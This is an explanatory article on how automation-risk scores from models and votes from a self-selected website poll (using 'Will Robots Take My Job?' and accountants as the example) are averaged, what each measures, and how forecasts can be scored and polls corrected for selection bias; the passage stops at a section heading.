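# How to combine model-based and lay forecasts of AI's effect on jobs

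## A website that averages a model's score with its visitors' votes

Pooling forecasts means combining several predictions of one event into a single prediction. Weather services and economists do it routinely because no single source is reliable enough to use alone. Predictions about AI and employment come mostly from researchers' models and from the public. The models give each occupation an exposure score, a number for how much of the occupation's work AI or other machines could do. Some websites collect the public's opinions with a self-selected poll, which anyone may answer and which does not sample from a defined population. The scores and poll results often differ, so a reader who wants one answer has to combine them.

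The website Will Robots Take My Job? showed visitors who looked up an occupation a "calculated" risk of automation from a model, a "polled" risk from other visitors' votes, and the average of the two. Accountants and auditors make a good test case because their page has drawn thousands of votes. HRM Asia's *Accountants and lawyers most fearful of being replaced by robots* (2019) also listed them among the most searched jobs on the site.

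### From a 2013 study to an in-house model

Mubashar Iqbal, a software developer, and Dimitar Raykov, a designer, launched the site on 30 May 2017. In *From Idea to 4M Page Views in 4 Weeks*, Iqbal recalls that Raykov wanted to build a website around a 2013 report on automation, and that they built it in about three weeks of evenings and weekends. More than 500,000 people visited in the first five days. The pages for the riskiest jobs carried the message "you are doomed".

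The report was *The Future of Employment*, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University. They used a statistical classifier to estimate a "probability of computerisation" for 702 US occupations, and concluded that about 47% of US employment was at risk. Accountants and auditors got 94%, which ranked them 589th from safest to most exposed. Frey and Osborne had hand-labelled accountants as automatable before they ran the classifier, so the high figure partly reflects their initial judgement.

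Iqbal told Furness, in *Will robots take your job?*, "Something like this is not going to be 100 percent accurate," though he added that the predictions might be too conservative. A bigger problem was that the site gave no time frame for its percentages. Darrow (2017), who noticed this in *Will a Robot Replace You at Work?*, guessed that it meant the next 20 years.

According to the *About* page of Will Robots Take My Job?, written by its current operator, who signs himself Mark, the site began polling its visitors in early 2019. In 2021 it added a "job score" from 0 to 10, which combined government employment data with both the polled and the calculated risks. At some point after March 2021, the site also replaced Frey and Osborne's probabilities with its own estimates. Alvy (2021), in *Una calculadora de la probabilidad de que se automatice tu puesto*, still found 94% for accounting and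 auditing that month.

*How our automation-risk scores are calculated*, the site's method page as of June 2026, sets out how the in-house model works:

1. The operator picks occupations where the answer looks clear. Some get the label "low replacement risk" because they plainly still need a person, and others get "high replacement risk" because machines could plainly take over the whole role. Mixed, ambiguous or only partly automatable occupations stay out of this set.
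2. A machine-learning model then learns which features go with each label. The features come from O\*NET, a US government database that rates occupations on abilities, skills, knowledge, activities and working conditions.
3. The model applies those patterns to every occupation with enough data and gives each one a score from 0% to 100%.

As described, the score measures how closely a job resembles the jobs that the operator already considered replaceable. No step uses records of occupations that machines have actually replaced. The operator calls the score a comparison tool, "not an exact forecast", and attaches no date to it.

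The same page describes visitors' votes as a "sense-check" that helps the operator to spot odd results and review assumptions but does not settle the score. If a surprising poll result can prompt the operator to revisit the model, the model's score already slightly reflects the poll, which matters for anyone who wants to average the two numbers.

### The average and what moved it

Will Robots Take My Job? asks visitors how likely it is that robots or AI will replace accountants and auditors within the next 20 years, and converts their answers into a percentage. Around January 2025, the Swedish version of the page, *Revisorer och revisorer*, showed a calculated risk of 69%, a polled risk of 60% and an average of 64%. By early 2026, the Czech version, *Účetní a revizoři*, showed the same calculated risk, but the polled risk had risen to 65% (6,924 votes) and the average to 67%. The page displayed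 that average at the top, next to the words "high risk".

These figures fit a plain mean, within rounding, with half the weight on each source. The number of voters made no difference. On the page for bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks, Will Robots Take My Job?'s *Boekhoudkundige, Accountant, en Audit Medewerkers*, the calculated risk was 100%, the polled risk was 82% and the average was 91%. Only 502 people had voted there, about a fourteenth of the number who voted on accountants, yet their votes still got half the weight. According to Will Robots Take My Job?'s *Explore your job's future*, the site's monthly chart of public opinion does use unequal weights, with more weight on votes about larger professions. Those weights are based on how many people work in a job, not on how accurate the votes are.

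In June 2026 the English page, *Accountants and Auditors*, showed a calculated risk of 39%, a polled risk of 66% from 7,029 votes, and no average. Its headline now read "low risk". The calculated risk had changed by thirty points in a few months, while the polled risk had changed by one.

AI did not get worse at accounting between January and June 2026, so the drop from 69% to 39% must come from the method. The operator says the modelling has moved away from "simple task automation" and towards the risk that machines replace the whole role, and that some older assumptions have changed. That risk is reasonable to measure, and 39% may well be the better number, but the two figures measure different things. The change also shows how much the old average depended on a choice that visitors never saw.

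The table below holds the poll at its June 2026 value of 66% and uses each calculated risk the site has shown for accountants. The 71% comes from a copy of Will Robots Take My Job?'s page *Accountants en Auditors* from about mid-2024.

| Calculated risk in use | Model | Average with a 66% poll |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to at least March 2021 | 94% | 80% |
| About mid-2024 | 71% | 68.5% |
| January 2025 to early 2026 | 69% | 67.5% |
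| June 2026 | 39% | 52.5% |

If public opinion stays the same, an equal-weight average changes by half as much as the model's score. The model's score fell by 55 points between the first row and the last, so the average falls by 27.5 points, from 80%, the top of the site's "high risk" band, to 52.5%, which is "moderate".

Other ways of scoring jobs have a similar problem. Many researchers now ask a large language model to rate how exposed each task in an occupation is to AI. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes a 2026 working paper in which Michelle Yin, Hoa Vu and Claudia Persico gave four such models the same rubric and task descriptions. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 rated accountants as highly exposed, while Google's Gemini 2.5 rated them as much less exposed. The estimated share of the average job's tasks that AI could affect ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on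 the model.

The disagreement is not always that large. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) similarly compared three newer models on 17,951 pairs of occupations and tasks. Their average exposure scores per occupation were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100, and they gave a score of zero to nearly the same share of tasks. Newer models may agree more, or that paper's rubric may leave them less room to differ. Either way, the models could agree closely and still be wrong, for example if all three made the same mistake about accounting.

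### Why average at all

There is a decent case for averaging, because the model and the voters are imperfect in different ways. The model works from general descriptions of an occupation and its maker's view of which jobs are replaceable. The voters include people who do the job every day, but also people who have a stake in the answer or know little about the job. When two sources err in opposite directions, averaging partly cancels their errors. If the right answer for accountants were 50%, the June 2026 figures of 39% and 66% would be off by 11 and 16 points, while their average would be off by only 2.5.

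The errors cancel only if one source is too high and the other too low. With the January 2025 figures of 69% and 60%, both sources would be too high, and the average of 64.5% would be further from the truth than the poll alone. A practical motive probably counted for more on a popular website, since a single percentage fits at the top of a page and is easy to share.

Whether the average is defensible comes down to three questions:

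- Do the two numbers estimate the same thing? The poll asks about the next 20 years, while the calculated score has no date. The clerks' page also listed an official projection that employment would fall by 5.0% by 2033, right beside a calculated risk of 100%. Those two figures can both be sensible only if "risk" means something other than lost jobs over the next decade.
- Is equal weight right? It would be a sensible choice if the model and the voters were about equally accurate, or if nobody could tell which was better.
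- What would do better? There are other ways to combine probabilities, and some of them use evidence about how well each source has done before.

The last two questions need a way to measure accuracy, and that in turn needs numbers that somebody can check.

### Forecasts, Brier scores and calibration

A forecast is a probability or a quantity that someone states for an event with a date and a way to check it. For example, someone might forecast a 70% chance that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics will report fewer than 1.4 million employed accountants and auditors for 2030. The bureau counted 1,448,290 in 2024, and the forecast can be checked when the 2030 figure comes out.

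The site's polled figure is close to a forecast because it has a time limit, but it has no test for whether a job has been "replaced". One commenter on the accountant page wrote in 2020 that their company had laid off most of its accountants and kept a few senior ones to monitor the software. Voters might disagree about whether that counts as replacement, and no published statistic would settle the question.

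Once a forecast has resolved, the usual way to grade it is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, and square the difference. For *N* questions, take the mean:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here *p* is the forecast and *o* is the outcome, and lower scores are better. A 70% forecast of an event that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the event does not happen, it scores 0.7² = 0.49. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question, so a long-run score above 0.25 is worse than answering 50% every time. Some forecasting tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so the 0.09 becomes 0.18.

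Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A source that gives clerks a 100% risk of replacement would score 1, the worst possible result, if the occupation survived. The averaged figure of 91% would score 0.83, barely better.

Squaring also rewards honesty. Suppose that the true chance of an event is *q* and a forecaster states *p*. The score to expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

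The forecaster can't change the term *q*(1 − *q*), and the other term is smallest when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who believes 70% but says 90% to sound decisive should expect to score 0.25 instead of 0.21.

A reader can learn very little about a forecaster from one question, because a good 70% forecast will still look bad three times in ten. Judging accuracy takes many questions, and so does judging calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives 70% to ten events and seven happen, those forecasts are well calibrated. If only four happen, the forecaster was overconfident, and a reader could correct for that by lowering the next 70% forecast.

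Well-calibrated forecasts are not always useful. Suppose three of ten occupations will shrink over the next five years. A forecaster who gives each occupation a 30% chance of shrinking is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21, but doesn't help identify which three will shrink. A forecaster who says 90% for the three that shrink and 10% for the other seven is slightly too cautious but gets a better score, 0.01. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell the occupations apart, so it is a better basis than calibration alone for deciding how much weight a source should get.

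Neither of the accountant figures has a Brier score yet. The poll's 20-year question opened in early 2019, so its first answers cannot be checked against what happened before 2039. The calculated score has no target date, so it can never be given a Brier score.

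## What an exposure score measures and how well it has predicted jobs

The calculated risk for accountants was originally Frey and Osborne's 94%, and the website's in-house model still uses much the same method. How Frey and Osborne calculated that figure shows what such a percentage can mean.

### How Frey and Osborne got 702 probabilities

For *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand, choosing the ones they felt most confident about. They read each occupation's description and task list in O\*NET and asked whether state-of-the-art computer-controlled equipment could do the work if enough data were available. They labelled an occupation 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and 0 otherwise. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, counted 37 ones and 33 zeros.

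Frey and Osborne expected three kinds of skill to hold automation back, and they chose nine O\*NET ratings to represent them. Finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped positions represent perceiving and handling objects. Originality and knowledge of fine arts represent creativity. Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others represent social intelligence. Most of the ratings describe the level of skill a job needs. For manual dexterity, a low level means screwing in a light bulb and a high level means performing open-heart surgery.

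Next they trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones. They used a Gaussian process, a flexible method that gives similar values to occupations with similar ratings and does not assume a straight-line relationship. For each occupation the classifier estimates a number *f*, which can be positive or negative, and turns it into a probability:

$$P(\text{label} = 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-f}}$$

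An *f* of 0 gives 50%, and an *f* of 2.75 gives 94%, the figure for accountants. Frey and Osborne's method moves *f* back towards 0 for occupations unlike any of the 70. A result near 50% can therefore mean that the classifier had little relevant data.

To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on half of the 70 labelled occupations, tested it on the other half, and repeated this for 100 random splits. Its average AUC was 0.894, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. This means that, given one occupation with each label, the classifier ranked the "automatable" one higher about 89% of the time. It could therefore reproduce the researchers' opinions, but the test couldn't show whether those opinions were right, because Frey and Osborne had no outcomes to compare them with.

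Finally, they ran the classifier on all 702 occupations and counted those at 70% or above as high risk, which gave the well-known figure of 47% of US employment. Coelli and Borland found that a cut-off of 50% would raise that share to 64%, and a cut-off of 90% would reduce it to 31%.

So the 94% is an estimate of how likely the researchers would be to call an occupation with accountants' ratings automatable. But Frey and Osborne treat their labels as imperfect readings of whether an occupation is "truly computerisable", and present the percentage as the probability that it is. This interpretation doesn't change the formula or the 70 labels, so the number stays the same. They add that nobody can judge the truth until machines have taken over the occupation, "at some indeterminate point in the future". The closest they come to a date is "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or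 two".

Frey and Osborne also write that they make no attempt to forecast changes in the mix of jobs. A probability of job loss would depend on whether employers buy the machines, whether the remaining work still needs people, and whether demand for accounting grows, all of which they deliberately left out.

Frey and Osborne's labels are also open to dispute, and accountants are one of Coelli and Borland's main examples. The O\*NET task list for accountants and auditors includes interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and developing new accounting systems. Coelli and Borland found it hard to see how the researchers could have agreed that machines could do all of these tasks. They also noticed that occupations needing more manual dexterity tended to get higher probabilities of automation, although Frey and Osborne had chosen dexterity as an obstacle to it.

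But AI has improved a great deal since 2013. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) argue in *Rethinking Automation Risk* that it has reduced all three obstacles, so some occupations that looked safe then may deserve higher scores now.

### Scores for what AI could do and for what people use it for

Most later scores are based on whether AI could help with each of an occupation's tasks, rather than whether machines could take over the whole occupation. The most influential scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated exposure to large language models. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of this research, their measure of exposure is the percentage of an occupation's tasks that a language-model tool can assist with. About 19% of US workers had at least half of their tasks exposed.

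The rubric separates tasks that a language model could help with directly from tasks where it would need additional software. The most common version of the score counts the first kind as 1, the second as 0.5, and any other task as 0. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), which uses GPT-4's ratings on this rubric, cautions that the score does not record whether workers complete tasks with AI.

The half credit for tasks that need extra software can change the score substantially. In an occupation with 20 equally important tasks, a language model might help directly with six, help with another eight only through extra software, and be unable to help with the remaining six. The score would be (6 + 4)/20, or 50%. It would be 30% with no credit for the software-dependent tasks and 70% with full credit.

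*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) used seven open-weight AI models to rate 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks. Its index counted fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores when exposure that depends on software nobody has built yet got half credit, but more when only direct exposure counted. The paper concludes that no data can settle how much credit to give for unbuilt software.

Other researchers measure exposure from what people already do with AI. Kiran Tomlinson and colleagues studied 200,000 anonymised US conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant from 2024. Broady and colleagues describe the Tomlinson team's "AI applicability score" as high when people use Copilot for an occupation's work activities, succeed at them, and cover a large share of each activity.

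Anthropic (2026) combines the two approaches in a measure called "Observed Exposure", which starts from the tasks that language models could theoretically speed up and checks which of them appear in usage data. Eloundou and colleagues had rated 97% of the tasks Anthropic observed as feasible. But some feasible tasks are missing from the data. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills for pharmacies as fully exposed, and Anthropic had never seen anyone use Claude for it.

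Usage data is also biased, because chatbot users are not a representative sample of workers. If few accountants use a product, its data will make accounting look less exposed than it is. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) ran the same employment analysis with usage scores from different platforms. The estimated effect on employment after ChatGPT's release varied by a factor of 1.9, and usage scores from one company's consumer and business products gave effects in opposite directions.

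These kinds of score also differ in which workers they rate as at risk. Older measures of computerisation tended to flag low-paid, repetitive work, according to *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), while recent ones flag analytical, administrative and managerial jobs. Some of this difference reflects a real change in technology, so old scores go out of date. Mouchel (2026) therefore argues that researchers should re-estimate scores periodically (*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*).

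### Tests against what happened to jobs

A score might still help predict employment, even if its makers never meant it as a forecast. Coelli and Borland tested this for Frey and Osborne's probabilities with data on 701 occupations. They asked only whether the probabilities helped at all to explain which occupations grew faster or slower between 2013 and 2018.

Taken alone, Frey and Osborne's probabilities had some predictive power. The best-fit line puts five-year job growth at 13.0% for an occupation with a probability of 0% and 6.4% for one at 100%. However, the probabilities explained only 2.4% of the variation in growth, and the high-risk occupations as a group still grew by about 7.4%. One of them, personal care aides, grew from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

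Coelli and Borland then added a classification that economists had used for years, which divides jobs into routine and non-routine, and into cognitive and manual. The gap in growth between jobs with probabilities of 0% and 100% shrank from 6.6 percentage points to 2.7, which could easily be chance. The classification alone explained 8.2% of the variation in job growth, and adding Frey and Osborne's probabilities raised that only to 8.4%. Routine cognitive jobs, such as clerical work, grew by about 1%, while the other groups grew by 11% to 12%. Since 81% of routine cognitive employment was in Frey and Osborne's high-risk category, their probabilities mostly repeated what the classification already captured.

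Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, tested whether vulnerable jobs had in fact become more automated, a step that comes before any effect on employment. They used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of US job were between 1999 and 2019. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability together explained about 15% of the variation in automation. Twenty-five ordinary job features from O\*NET explained about 55%, and adding the vulnerability measures explained little more. The best predictor was whether the speed of equipment sets the pace of work.

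They also found that increases in automation did not predict changes in pay or employment. If that holds in general, even a perfect forecast of automation would be little help in predicting job numbers. Hanson concedes in *Automation*, a blog post about the paper, that the experts' standards may have drifted over the two decades, which could have hidden a large rise in automation.

A 2022 review from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) covers 27 occupations that prominent writers had used as examples of jobs at risk from AI and robots. Total employment in these occupations grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly more than the 6.6% for all jobs. It grew by 13.9% in the ten occupations that earlier computers had affected little, such as truck drivers and fast-food workers, and by only 2.7% in the other 17.

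A few occupations in the review did shrink fast. Telemarketing jobs fell by 51%, computer programming jobs by 41%, and tax preparer jobs, the closest on the list to accounting, by 10%. In 2008, BLS had projected declines of only 11% for telemarketers and 3% for programmers, and 3% growth for tax preparers. Official projections can therefore miss steep declines too, although they came close for the 27 occupations as a whole.

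The review also gives a base rate, or past frequency, for steep declines in an occupation's jobs. Between 1999 and 2018, about 15% of occupations, with 9% of all jobs, shrank by a quarter or more per decade. BLS contrasts this with Frey and Osborne's 47%, which it reads as a forecast of the share of jobs that would disappear in 20 years. Frey and Osborne made no such forecast, so the comparison is evidence against the popular reading of their work more than against the work itself.

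Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025) found the most encouraging results in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, which uses unemployment benefit records instead of job totals. For each combination of broad occupation group, US state and month from 2010 to 2020, they calculated "unemployment risk" as the number of people receiving benefits divided by the sum of that number and the number employed. They tested how much of the variation in this risk each of a dozen published scores explained. Frey and Osborne's probabilities explained 0.1%, and the best single score, by Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn, explained 10.7%.

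Combining the scores worked much better. Frank and colleagues used LASSO, a form of regression that estimates a weight for each input and can set the weights of useless inputs to zero. The combination explained 29.8% of the variation. A model with education, skills, state and time of year but no scores explained 57.4%, and adding the scores raised that to 75.5%. The improvement was similar on data held back from the fitting.

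This result doesn't show that averaging several sources would help, because LASSO fitted its weights to the outcomes, and some came out negative. In the full model, a higher probability from Frey and Osborne went with lower unemployment risk after accounting for the other scores, and an equal-weight average can't make that kind of correction.

There are also reasons to doubt that the 18-point improvement measures the effect of AI. Frank and colleagues say they have not shown cause and effect. One of the scores that received some weight measures exposure to large language models, which hardly any employer used before 2020, so it must have picked up some other difference between occupations. The data also covers only about two dozen broad occupation groups, so a dozen scores may partly help the model recognise groups where unemployment is usually high, such as construction.

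In the most recent of these tests, Broady and colleagues matched 70 occupations from the top and bottom of Tomlinson and colleagues' Copilot ranking with Frey and Osborne's probabilities. They then compared the ranking and the probabilities with changes in employment from 2019 to 2024. Accountants were not among the 70 occupations.

| Frey and Osborne's probability | Occupations | Occupations that lost jobs | Average change in employment |
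|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | 21 | −3% |
| Moderate (30% to 70%) | 18 | 11 | −6% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | 8 | +8% |

The low-risk occupations did best on average, as Frey and Osborne's ranking would suggest. The moderate group did worse than the high-risk one, but only because employment of fashion and other models rose by 131%. Without them, the high-risk average would also be about −6%. It was much harder to predict whether a given occupation would grow or shrink, since half of the low-risk occupations lost jobs too.

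Under the Copilot scores, in contrast, total employment rose by about 4% in the occupations where AI was most applicable and fell by about 1% in those where it was least applicable. Broady and colleagues suggest that AI may have made workers in the first group more productive without replacing them, at least at first. Their comparison is purely descriptive, and the pandemic hit many manual jobs during the same years.

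### Why the tests disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Coelli and Borland found little in job totals, while Frank and colleagues found more in benefit claims. Job totals can hide a lot of disruption, since a company may lay off some accountants and hire others with different skills. Frank and colleagues found only a weak correlation (−0.13) between an occupation's share of employment and its unemployment risk.

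AI might also affect hiring before it affects either of those. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found that since the introduction of large language models, rates of finding and switching jobs have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for other workers. Fewer openings can hurt new entrants for some time without much change in the total number employed.

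The tests also cover short periods. Coelli and Borland's main test covers five years and stops in 2018. The BLS review's actual figures and Scholl and Hanson's reports run to 2019, and Frank and colleagues' records run to 2020. Of the five tests, only Broady and colleagues' extends beyond the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and only by about two years. Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" from 2013 would end between 2023 and 2033. These results are decent evidence that the scores did not predict the job changes of the 2010s, but weak evidence about the 2030s, when AI may be able to do far more of an accountant's work.

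### When AI models do the rating

When an AI model does the rating, the choice of model is another source of error in rubric scores. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) found that average exposure under the 2023 rubric differed by a factor of 3.6 across three leading models, and that agreement fell as low as 57%.

They then repeated one employment analysis with each set of ratings, using difference-in-differences, which compares how employment changed over the same period in more exposed and less exposed groups. For individual workers, the estimated effect of exposure varied 2.4-fold depending on which model did the rating. For counties, it ranged from a statistically significant fall in employment to a rise that was not distinguishable from zero, so the choice of model could change a researcher's conclusion about AI and jobs.

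*Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (IZA World of Labor, 2026), Yin's summary for a general audience, describes the second result as a prediction of "employment gains", which is stronger than the paper supports. Yin's explanation for the disagreement is more persuasive. The models may differ because the question is vague, since "exposure" could mean that AI can do some tasks, that it can do most of them, that productivity will rise or that jobs will disappear. Yin recommends publishing the range of plausible estimates instead of one number.

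Other results suggest that the problem affects the size of scores more than the order of occupations. The three newer models in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* agreed strongly on the ranking, though individual occupations could get different scores. One model had a higher average mainly because it gave the tasks it rated above zero an average of 59.6 out of 100, compared with about 52 for the others. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, giving the raters more context shifted the level of exposure more than it improved the ranking.

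### What a score is good for

A score is therefore most useful for ranking occupations, and mostly within one method, because rankings differ a lot between methods. Frank and colleagues found that one published score typically explained only about 7% of the variation in another, and some pairs of scores were negatively correlated. Frey and Osborne, for example, placed accountants among the most automatable occupations, while Coelli and Borland's classification puts them in the non-routine cognitive group, whose employment grew by about 12% between 2013 and 2018.

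An exposure score should change a forecast only slightly, even if it ranks occupations sensibly. On Coelli and Borland's fitted line, accountants' score of 94% implies job growth about 6 points lower over five years than for an occupation scored at 0%. After allowing for the type of work, the difference is about 2.5 points, with a margin of error that includes zero. An equal-weight average treats the score's percentage as a forecast, even though its size depends heavily on the labels, the rubric and the rater.

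## What a self-selected poll measures

Visitors answer the site's 20-year question by picking a verbal label rather than stating a probability, and the site turns the labels into a percentage.

### How clicks become a percentage

When a voter leaves a comment on Will Robots Take My Job, the site prints their answer beside their name. On the *Computer Programmers* page, the answers are "No chance", "Low", "Uncertain", "Moderate" and "Highly likely". The only explanation on the home page is that votes run from 0% to 100%. The published figures fit a rule in which the five answers count as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and the polled risk is the mean of the votes.

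The evidence for this rule comes from occupations with very few votes. In May 2025, Will Robots Take My Job's *Jobs at High Risk of Automation* ranked 887 occupations by polled risk, to two decimal places. Loan interviewers and clerks ranked highest, at 96.43%, which is 27/28. Each vote is worth up to four quarters on the supposed scale, so six votes for "Highly likely" and one for "Moderate" would total 27 out of a possible 28. The occupation's own page, *Loan Interviewers and Clerks*, still had only seven votes in June 2026.

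Three other occupations near the top fit the same rule. Their later vote counts come from the site's pages *Patternmakers, Metal and Plastic*, *Rock Splitters, Quarry* and *Cytogenetic Technologists*.

| Occupation | Polled risk, May 2025 | As a fraction | Votes that would give it | Votes on a later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan interviewers and clerks | 96.43% | 27/28 | 7 | 7 |
| Patternmakers, metal and plastic | 96.43% | 27/28 | 7 | 9 |
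| Rock splitters, quarry | 94.64% | 53/56 | 14 | 16 |
| Cytogenetic technologists | 93.75% | 15/16 | 4 | 6 |

The scale and the May 2025 vote counts are inferences, but the rock splitters' later figure of 91% from 16 votes also fits them. Sixteen votes can add up to at most 64 quarters, and 58 is the only total that rounds to 91%. Two new votes would therefore have added five quarters to the earlier 53, as one "Highly likely" and one "Low" would. This suggests that the site gives old and new votes equal weight.

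A few votes can produce an extreme average, so many of the top-ranked occupations are ones with few votes. Of the top five, only cashiers had many. The site had collected 149,299 votes, an average of about 168 per occupation, but accountants and programmers had thousands each. By June 2026 the site had sensibly stopped showing a percentage on the pages with six, seven and nine votes.

One persistent visitor can change an occupation's ranking, as may have happened with cytogenetic technologists, who study chromosomes. Two comments from mid-2025, posted two weeks apart and apparently by the same person, are both labeled "No chance". If those were the two votes added since the ranking, they cut the polled risk from 93.75% to 62.5%, which would have moved the occupation from fifth place to outside the top hundred.

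Accountants have too many votes for that to happen, but the conversion of votes to percentages affects them too. The site labels a risk of 41% to 60% "moderate", yet it apparently counts a "Moderate" vote as 75%. It counts a "Highly likely" vote as 100%, although someone who picks it may mean 85% or 90%. Suppose one person votes "No chance", two "Low", one "Uncertain", two "Moderate" and four "Highly likely". The site's rule gives 65%, close to the real figure for accountants. If "Low" counted as 10%, "Moderate" as 50% and "Highly likely" as 90%, the same ten votes would give 53%.

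The mean also does not show how much voters disagree. A polled risk of 50% could come from voters who are all unsure, or from voters split evenly between "No chance" and "Highly likely". Someone combining the poll with another source would treat those two cases differently.

### Who turns up to vote

The people who vote on accountants could be accountants, students choosing a degree, programmers who build accounting software or visitors who were looking up another job. The site doesn't publish a breakdown of voters, but the comments give some idea of how much self-selection can matter.

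In early 2026, the Czech version of the accountant page at Will Robots Take My Job? displayed 17 comments with a vote attached. Fourteen of those commenters had chosen "No chance" or "Low". The 17 votes averaged about 26% on the 0-to-100 scale, while all 6,924 voters averaged 65%. The displayed comments are a small selection from 167, perhaps the most popular ones, so they do not represent commenters in general. Still, a reader who judged opinion from them would have underestimated the voters' average by about 39 points. The voters could be unrepresentative too, because voting also takes a little effort and interest.

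Voters can also see the site's own estimate before they answer. On Will Robots Take My Job's *Graphic Designers* page, one commenter disputed the site's reasons for a 34% risk, and another found it "scary" that the figure had been under 5% a couple of years earlier. These comments show that some visitors react to the estimate, though not how much it influences votes. To the extent that it does, averaging the poll with the model's estimate counts that estimate twice.

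### What 7,029 votes are worth

A random sample of 7,029 people would have a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way if their answers had a standard deviation of 35 points, which is a reasonable guess for answers spread over this scale. That calculation assumes that whether people respond is unrelated to their answers.

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, worked out what happens when it does. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for the gap between the average opinion of the people who answered and the average opinion of the whole population:

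$$\bar{y}_{\text{voters}} - \bar{y}_{\text{everyone}} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here *f* is the share of the population that answered, σ is the standard deviation of opinion across the population, and ρ is the correlation between answering and opinion. To calculate ρ, one would score everyone in the population 1 if they answered and 0 if they did not, then correlate those scores with their opinions. If worried people are more likely to answer, ρ is positive and the poll overstates worry. In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance.

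The formula holds because the gap equals the covariance between voting and opinion, divided by *f*. The covariance is ρ times the product of the two standard deviations. Voting equals 1 for the share *f* of people who vote and 0 for everyone else, so its standard deviation is √(*f*(1 − *f*)). Dividing that by *f* gives the square root in the formula.

It is then possible to ask how many random answers would be equally accurate. The mean of a random sample of *m* people has an expected squared error of about σ²/*m*. Setting this equal to the square of Meng's gap gives

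$$m = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

Meng applied this to the 2016 US presidential election. In a large academic survey, the correlation between answering the survey and supporting Donald Trump was about −0.005, which most researchers would treat as zero. With that correlation, a survey answered by 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people, is only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Meng calls this the "Big Data Paradox" because more data makes people more confident in a wrong estimate.

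The result of the accountant poll depends on whose opinion the votes are supposed to represent. The table uses a correlation of the same size, 0.005, and a standard deviation of 35 points.

| Population | Size | Share that voted | Gap between voters and population | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accountants and auditors | 1.45 million | 0.49% | 2.5 points | about 195 |
| US adults | 260 million | 0.0027% | 34 points | about 1 |

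Even the first row is generous, since it assumes that every voter is an American accountant. The second row uses the same correlation of 0.005, but so few people have voted that it implies a 34-point gap between the voters' average and the public's. A gap that large would be remarkable, so the real correlation could well be smaller.

A simpler way to use Meng's result is to guess the gap between the voters' average answer and the population's. Whatever the size of the population, the poll is about as accurate as a random sample of (σ/gap)² people, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. If σ is 35 points and voters are on average 10 points more pessimistic than the people they are meant to represent, the poll is about as accurate as a random sample of 12 people. Adding another 7,000 voters with the same bias would not improve it.

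Researchers can rarely measure such gaps because they rarely know the true figure for the whole population. COVID-19 vaccination was an exception, since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compiled records of the doses given. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), by Valerie Bradley and colleagues, compared those records with surveys of American adults. One, run through Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week, and another, from the Census Bureau, collected about 75,000. Both overestimated how many adults had had a first dose. Bradley and colleagues found that a survey of 250,000 people can be no more accurate than a random sample of 10, which would typically miss a share near one half by about 16 points.

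Professionals designed those surveys, which asked people for a simple fact about themselves. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (2025) found similar errors in Germany, where 34 surveys of vaccination among adults under 60 had a median error of 9.8 points. Some were over 10 points too low and others almost 18 points too high. A 10-point gap is therefore a moderate guess for a website poll.

A biased survey can still be useful for tracking changes in opinion. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2024) applied Meng's method to the Facebook survey in India. The survey was poor at estimating the level of vaccination, but it was equivalent to a larger random sample when the researchers used it to estimate changes over time or differences between men and women. If a survey is always about 10 points too high, the error cancels when you subtract one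 reading from another. So a rise in the accountant poll may be more informative than its level, if the same sort of people keep voting.

### Why a forecast doesn't need a representative sample

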